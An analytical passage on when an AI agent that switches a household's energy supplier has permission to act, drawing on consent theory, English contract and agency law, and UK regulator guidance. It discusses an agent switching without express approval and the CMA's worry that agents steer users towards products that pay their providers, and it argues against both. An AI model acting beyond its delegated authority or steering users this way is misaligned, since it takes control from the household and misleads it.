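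### What the household would have said

The agent might instead argue that the household would agree if it ever read the notices. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines when this kind of reasoning works. One of his examples is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent, and this patient can't give it, but she would have if she had been awake, and that seems to make a difference.

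Enoch considers two objections. One is that consent is a power, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Consent that a person would have given is then no more use than water that would have been there is to someone who is thirsty. The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and her wish to live already justifies the transfusion. In outline, the argument runs:

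1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of her underlying reasons.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

The second objection seems to damage the agent's case. If the £260 is the only reason to think the household would agree, then saying "it would have agreed" just repeats that the switch is a good deal.

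To answer the objections, Enoch asks why actual consent matters in a given situation, and then whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. He compares two more unconscious patients who would have refused the transfusion, a Christian Scientist with a religious objection and a patient who is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the patient who fears needles. He is unsure about the Christian Scientist, but finds treating her at least more troubling. Her refusal reflects commitments that she endorses and that make her who she is, while the other patient may see the fear as a nuisance to overcome.

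He argues that the difference remains even if both patients would be glad of the transfusion afterwards. So although the search engine and coin-toss studies treated a lack of regret as evidence that a change was good for someone, it doesn't show whether anyone was entitled to make that change.

Enoch connects this with two parts of autonomy. *Non-alienation* is living in line with one's deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is having the final say. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. In a later article, Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and that people live more autonomously when they have more control over their lives.

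If the household has ignored the notices because it hates forms, its reluctance is like the fear of needles. If the household belongs to a co-operative that runs its current supplier, leaving might go against something it cares about deeply. An agent that already has authority to switch should use such knowledge to decide which suppliers to avoid.

The same knowledge can't give the agent authority it lacks. Who supplies a home and who may take money from the household's bank account seem to be mainly matters of sovereignty, so even a correct guess at the household's answer would not give the agent the final say. The household is also awake, so the agent could telephone, whereas the doctors have nobody to ask.

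A closer parallel to the transfusion would be a user who is unreachable in hospital when their home insurance runs out at midnight. Renewing the same policy for a month would prevent a serious loss, and the user could cancel it later. A similar, very narrow doctrine in English law, *agency of necessity*, can let someone act for another person in an emergency when there is no practical way to get instructions.

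### Four kinds of permission

The table shows what the household would have to do to give each kind of permission, and what the agent could then fairly do.

| Kind of permission | What the household has done | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | Said yes to this tariff | Make this switch on these terms |
| Standing authority | Agreed in advance to switches within set limits | Make any switch within those limits until the authority ends |
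| Silence after notice | Not objected to an announced switch | Nothing, unless the law or an earlier agreement gives silence that effect |
| Presumed consent | Nothing, but the agent expects it would agree | At most, a reversible stopgap when there is no time to ask |

Express consent is the clearest kind, but it covers only what the user agreed to. If a user approves a tariff that closes before the agent can apply, and the next best one costs £30 more, the agent has to ask again.

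Standing authority and silence after notice can look the same on the day of the switch, because in both cases the household receives a message and does nothing. But with standing authority, the household has already decided what its silence will mean, as the journalist did when he signed up for automatic switching.

### How the law treats silence

Under English contract law, silence has not counted as acceptance since *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". The nephew did not reply, but he told the auctioneer, Bindley, to keep the horse out of a sale of his farm stock. Bindley sold it by mistake. Felthouse sued Bindley and lost because the nephew had never accepted the offer, so the horse did not belong to Felthouse.

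The court accepted that the nephew meant his uncle to have the horse, and it had far better evidence of his wishes than the agent has of the household's. There was still no contract, because the nephew had not told his uncle. One person can't require another to reply to avoid being bound by a bargain.

The Court of Appeal later suggested an exception that would support standing authority. In *Re Selectmove* (1995), it indicated that silence might count as acceptance if the person receiving the offer had said that it would, though it did not have to decide the point. A household that tells its agent "go ahead unless I object within ten days" has taken on the job of speaking up, which it does not do merely by receiving a letter with a deadline.

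Under the law of agency, an agent has *actual authority* to do whatever the principal, the person it acts for, has agreed to. It can also have *apparent authority* if the principal has led an outsider to believe that it may act. If the household gave the agent its account password and told the supplier to deal with the agent, the supplier might be able to hold the household to a switch it never approved. Software is not a legal person, so the "agent" in these rules would normally be the company that provides it.

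A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*, but generally only if the principal knows the important facts. Courts can infer ratification from conduct, and sometimes from the silence of someone who knew what had happened and could be expected to object. If the household learned of the switch, compared the bills and kept paying the new supplier, it may well have ratified the switch. If the direct debit changed and nobody looked, the case for ratification would be much weaker. An agent that switches first and hopes for approval later therefore depends on a so far inattentive user to notice the change.

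Under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must give it by a statement or another clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. But consent is only one lawful basis for using personal data, and an organisation may instead rely on, for example, a legal obligation or a public task that the law gives it.

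The British government's 2021 plan for opt-out energy switching relied on legal powers to share data, rather than treating failure to object as consent. It therefore did not have to pretend that someone who never opened the letter had agreed. This approach also makes Parliament and the regulator, rather than the customer, responsible for authorising the switch. A private company has no such powers, so it can't copy the scheme just by sending the same letters.

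### How much people want to delegate

Mills's review for the FCA describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the human. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the household's tariff.

| Level | Human's role | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Explain the present tariff when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Compare tariffs together with the user |
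| 3 | Consultant | Draw up a plan to switch and ask what the user prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Fill in the application and wait for a yes |
| 5 | Observer | Switch within agreed limits and keep a record |

Express consent is enough for the first four levels, and only the fifth needs standing authority. Fewer people are willing to use AI as its autonomy increases. In April 2026, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British adults with bank accounts for the review. Mills reports that 36% would use AI that assists them with their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. Among people who already used AI, 28% would use AI that acts by itself in this way. Of the whole sample, 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

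Members of an online panel were reacting to imaginary products, and the Danish electricity study found a large gap between what people intended and what they did, so the 20% is probably a poor forecast of how many will sign up. It is better evidence that an agent shouldn't presume consent to act alone, since most people did not say they wanted this even when a survey described it to them.

The households that lose most from inertia may also be the slowest to delegate. People who used AI for their finances tended to be younger, in work and on higher incomes. Only 7% of people dealing with bills and subscriptions used AI to do so, compared with 20% of those reviewing investments. A standing authority does not help people who never set one up, like the man with memory problems whom Ofgem's researchers interviewed about opt-out switching.

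The survey also suggests that some consent would be poorly informed. Only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong. The rest believed that they had protection or didn't know. Someone who gives an agent authority in the mistaken belief that they are protected has agreed to a bigger risk than they realise.

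### What British regulators expect of AI agents

Regulators have so far applied existing law to AI agents instead of writing a separate code. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) describes a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes", and asks whether an agent will be a "faithful servant". The CMA worries that an agent could steer people towards products that earn its provider more, and that close personalisation would make the steering harder to see.

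The CMA gives the example of an agent much like the household's, which looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, switches providers within limits the user has set, and alerts the user before any decision that is irreversible or has a large effect. The suggested safeguards include disclosing commercial ties, keeping thorough records, accepting liability when the agent goes beyond its instructions, and requiring confirmation for high-risk actions. So if the user doesn't answer a request to confirm a high-risk action, the agent should not go ahead. The CMA doesn't specify how an agent should treat silence in ordinary cases, and an energy switch could count as either ordinary or high-risk.

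The CMA published guidance for businesses on the same day. According to *Free agent?*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law.

On 30 October, the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the Information Commission (ICO), issued a joint statement through their forum, the DRCF. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use these agents. Ofgem is not a member of the DRCF, although switching energy supplier may be one of the first jobs many people give an agent.

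Regulators don't yet share a vocabulary. Ashurst describes a separate DRCF scale with the levels tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. "Operator" means an AI system at the third level of that scale, but the human at the first level in the Mills Review. A company that promised to keep its product at "operator" level could be offering either a system that explains tariffs or one that takes actions.

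Regulators issued more warnings than rules for the rest of the autumn. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence in October for guidance and a statutory code on AI agents. An ICO director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects from companies launching personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open".

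A week later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges borrowing, makes payments easier or takes investment decisions for consumers.

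### What a standing authority should specify

Suppose the household answers the phone and asks the agent to handle its electricity. "Get me the best deal" would be a poor instruction, because it leaves the agent to decide what counts as best and how much risk to take. A usable authorisation should cover five things.

| Term | What the household might agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | Electricity only, and no change to how it pays |
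| Limits | Switch only to save at least £100 a year after fees, with a supplier that meets a set service rating, and never more than once a year |
| Notice | Ten days' warning by text and post, giving the supplier's name, the price and any commission |
| Reversal | Help to go back until a month after the first bill, at the provider's expense if the agent broke the limits |
| Expiry | Two years, or sooner if the household moves or the provider changes how it earns money |

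Each term deals with a problem from the earlier cases, such as cheap suppliers that failed and a switch-back period that could end before the first bill. The household should also be able to cancel the whole authority at any time, as easily as it was given.

Limits are more dependable when software enforces them. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, uses the law of agency to identify what could go wrong with AI agents. He argues that ordinary software design already deals with several of these problems, perhaps more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. For example, a payment system that stores a household's spending limit can refuse a payment that exceeds it, instead of leaving a court to award damages after the agent has overspent.

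A limit on an agent's authority works only if the company it deals with knows the limit, which at present it often can't. Britain's open banking rules require a person to click to approve access, which is poorly suited to an agent that may act weeks later and with several firms. Mills argues that a firm should be able to check, when an agent acts, that the action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". Britain has no standard way to do this and no register of who operates which agent. Until it is clear who pays for an agent's mistakes, cautious firms will probably ask the customer to confirm each step, which brings back the effort the household was trying to avoid.

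### When nobody revisits the authority

A standing authority can itself become a default, kept in place by the inertia the agent was meant to overcome. The household might sign up in 2027, stop reading the notices by 2028, and in 2032 still have an agent acting on wishes the household no longer holds. The CMA warns that long delegation may leave people less able to notice errors, or to see that an agent has drifted from what they want.

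Part of the reply is that people can delegate a task precisely so that they don't have to keep checking it, as when they hire accountants to stop thinking about tax. Most of the inertia-prone newspaper readers in the subscription experiment seemed to know that they would forget to cancel, and someone who expects to neglect their tariff in the same way has a good reason to hand it over. Unlike a customer who drifts onto a supplier's default, a household that signed such an authority also made a decision at the start and limited what its later neglect could cost.

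That reply gets weaker as the decision ages, so the authority needs an expiry date, but expiry can also leave households worse off. Suppose 1,000 households gave authority two years ago and 100 of them now want to end it. If the authority runs until someone cancels, and 30 of the 100 do, the agent keeps acting for 70 households that no longer want it to. If it ends unless the household renews, and half of the other 900 renew, 450 households lose a service they still want. If each of the 70 loses £150 a year and each of the 450 misses a £260 annual saving, open-ended authority costs households £10,500 a year and automatic expiry costs them £117,000.

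On money alone, the authority should continue. But the 70 also lose some of their say over their own contracts, and the £10,500 does not include that loss. A better design would make fewer households depend on a renewal message. The agent could let the authority continue for any household that has recently shown attention, such as by changing a limit or replying to a notice, and telephone only the rest.

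Some households will not answer when the agent's authority expires, so each household should decide at the outset what happens in that case. It might let the agent renew with the current supplier for one more year at the best price available, and then stop.
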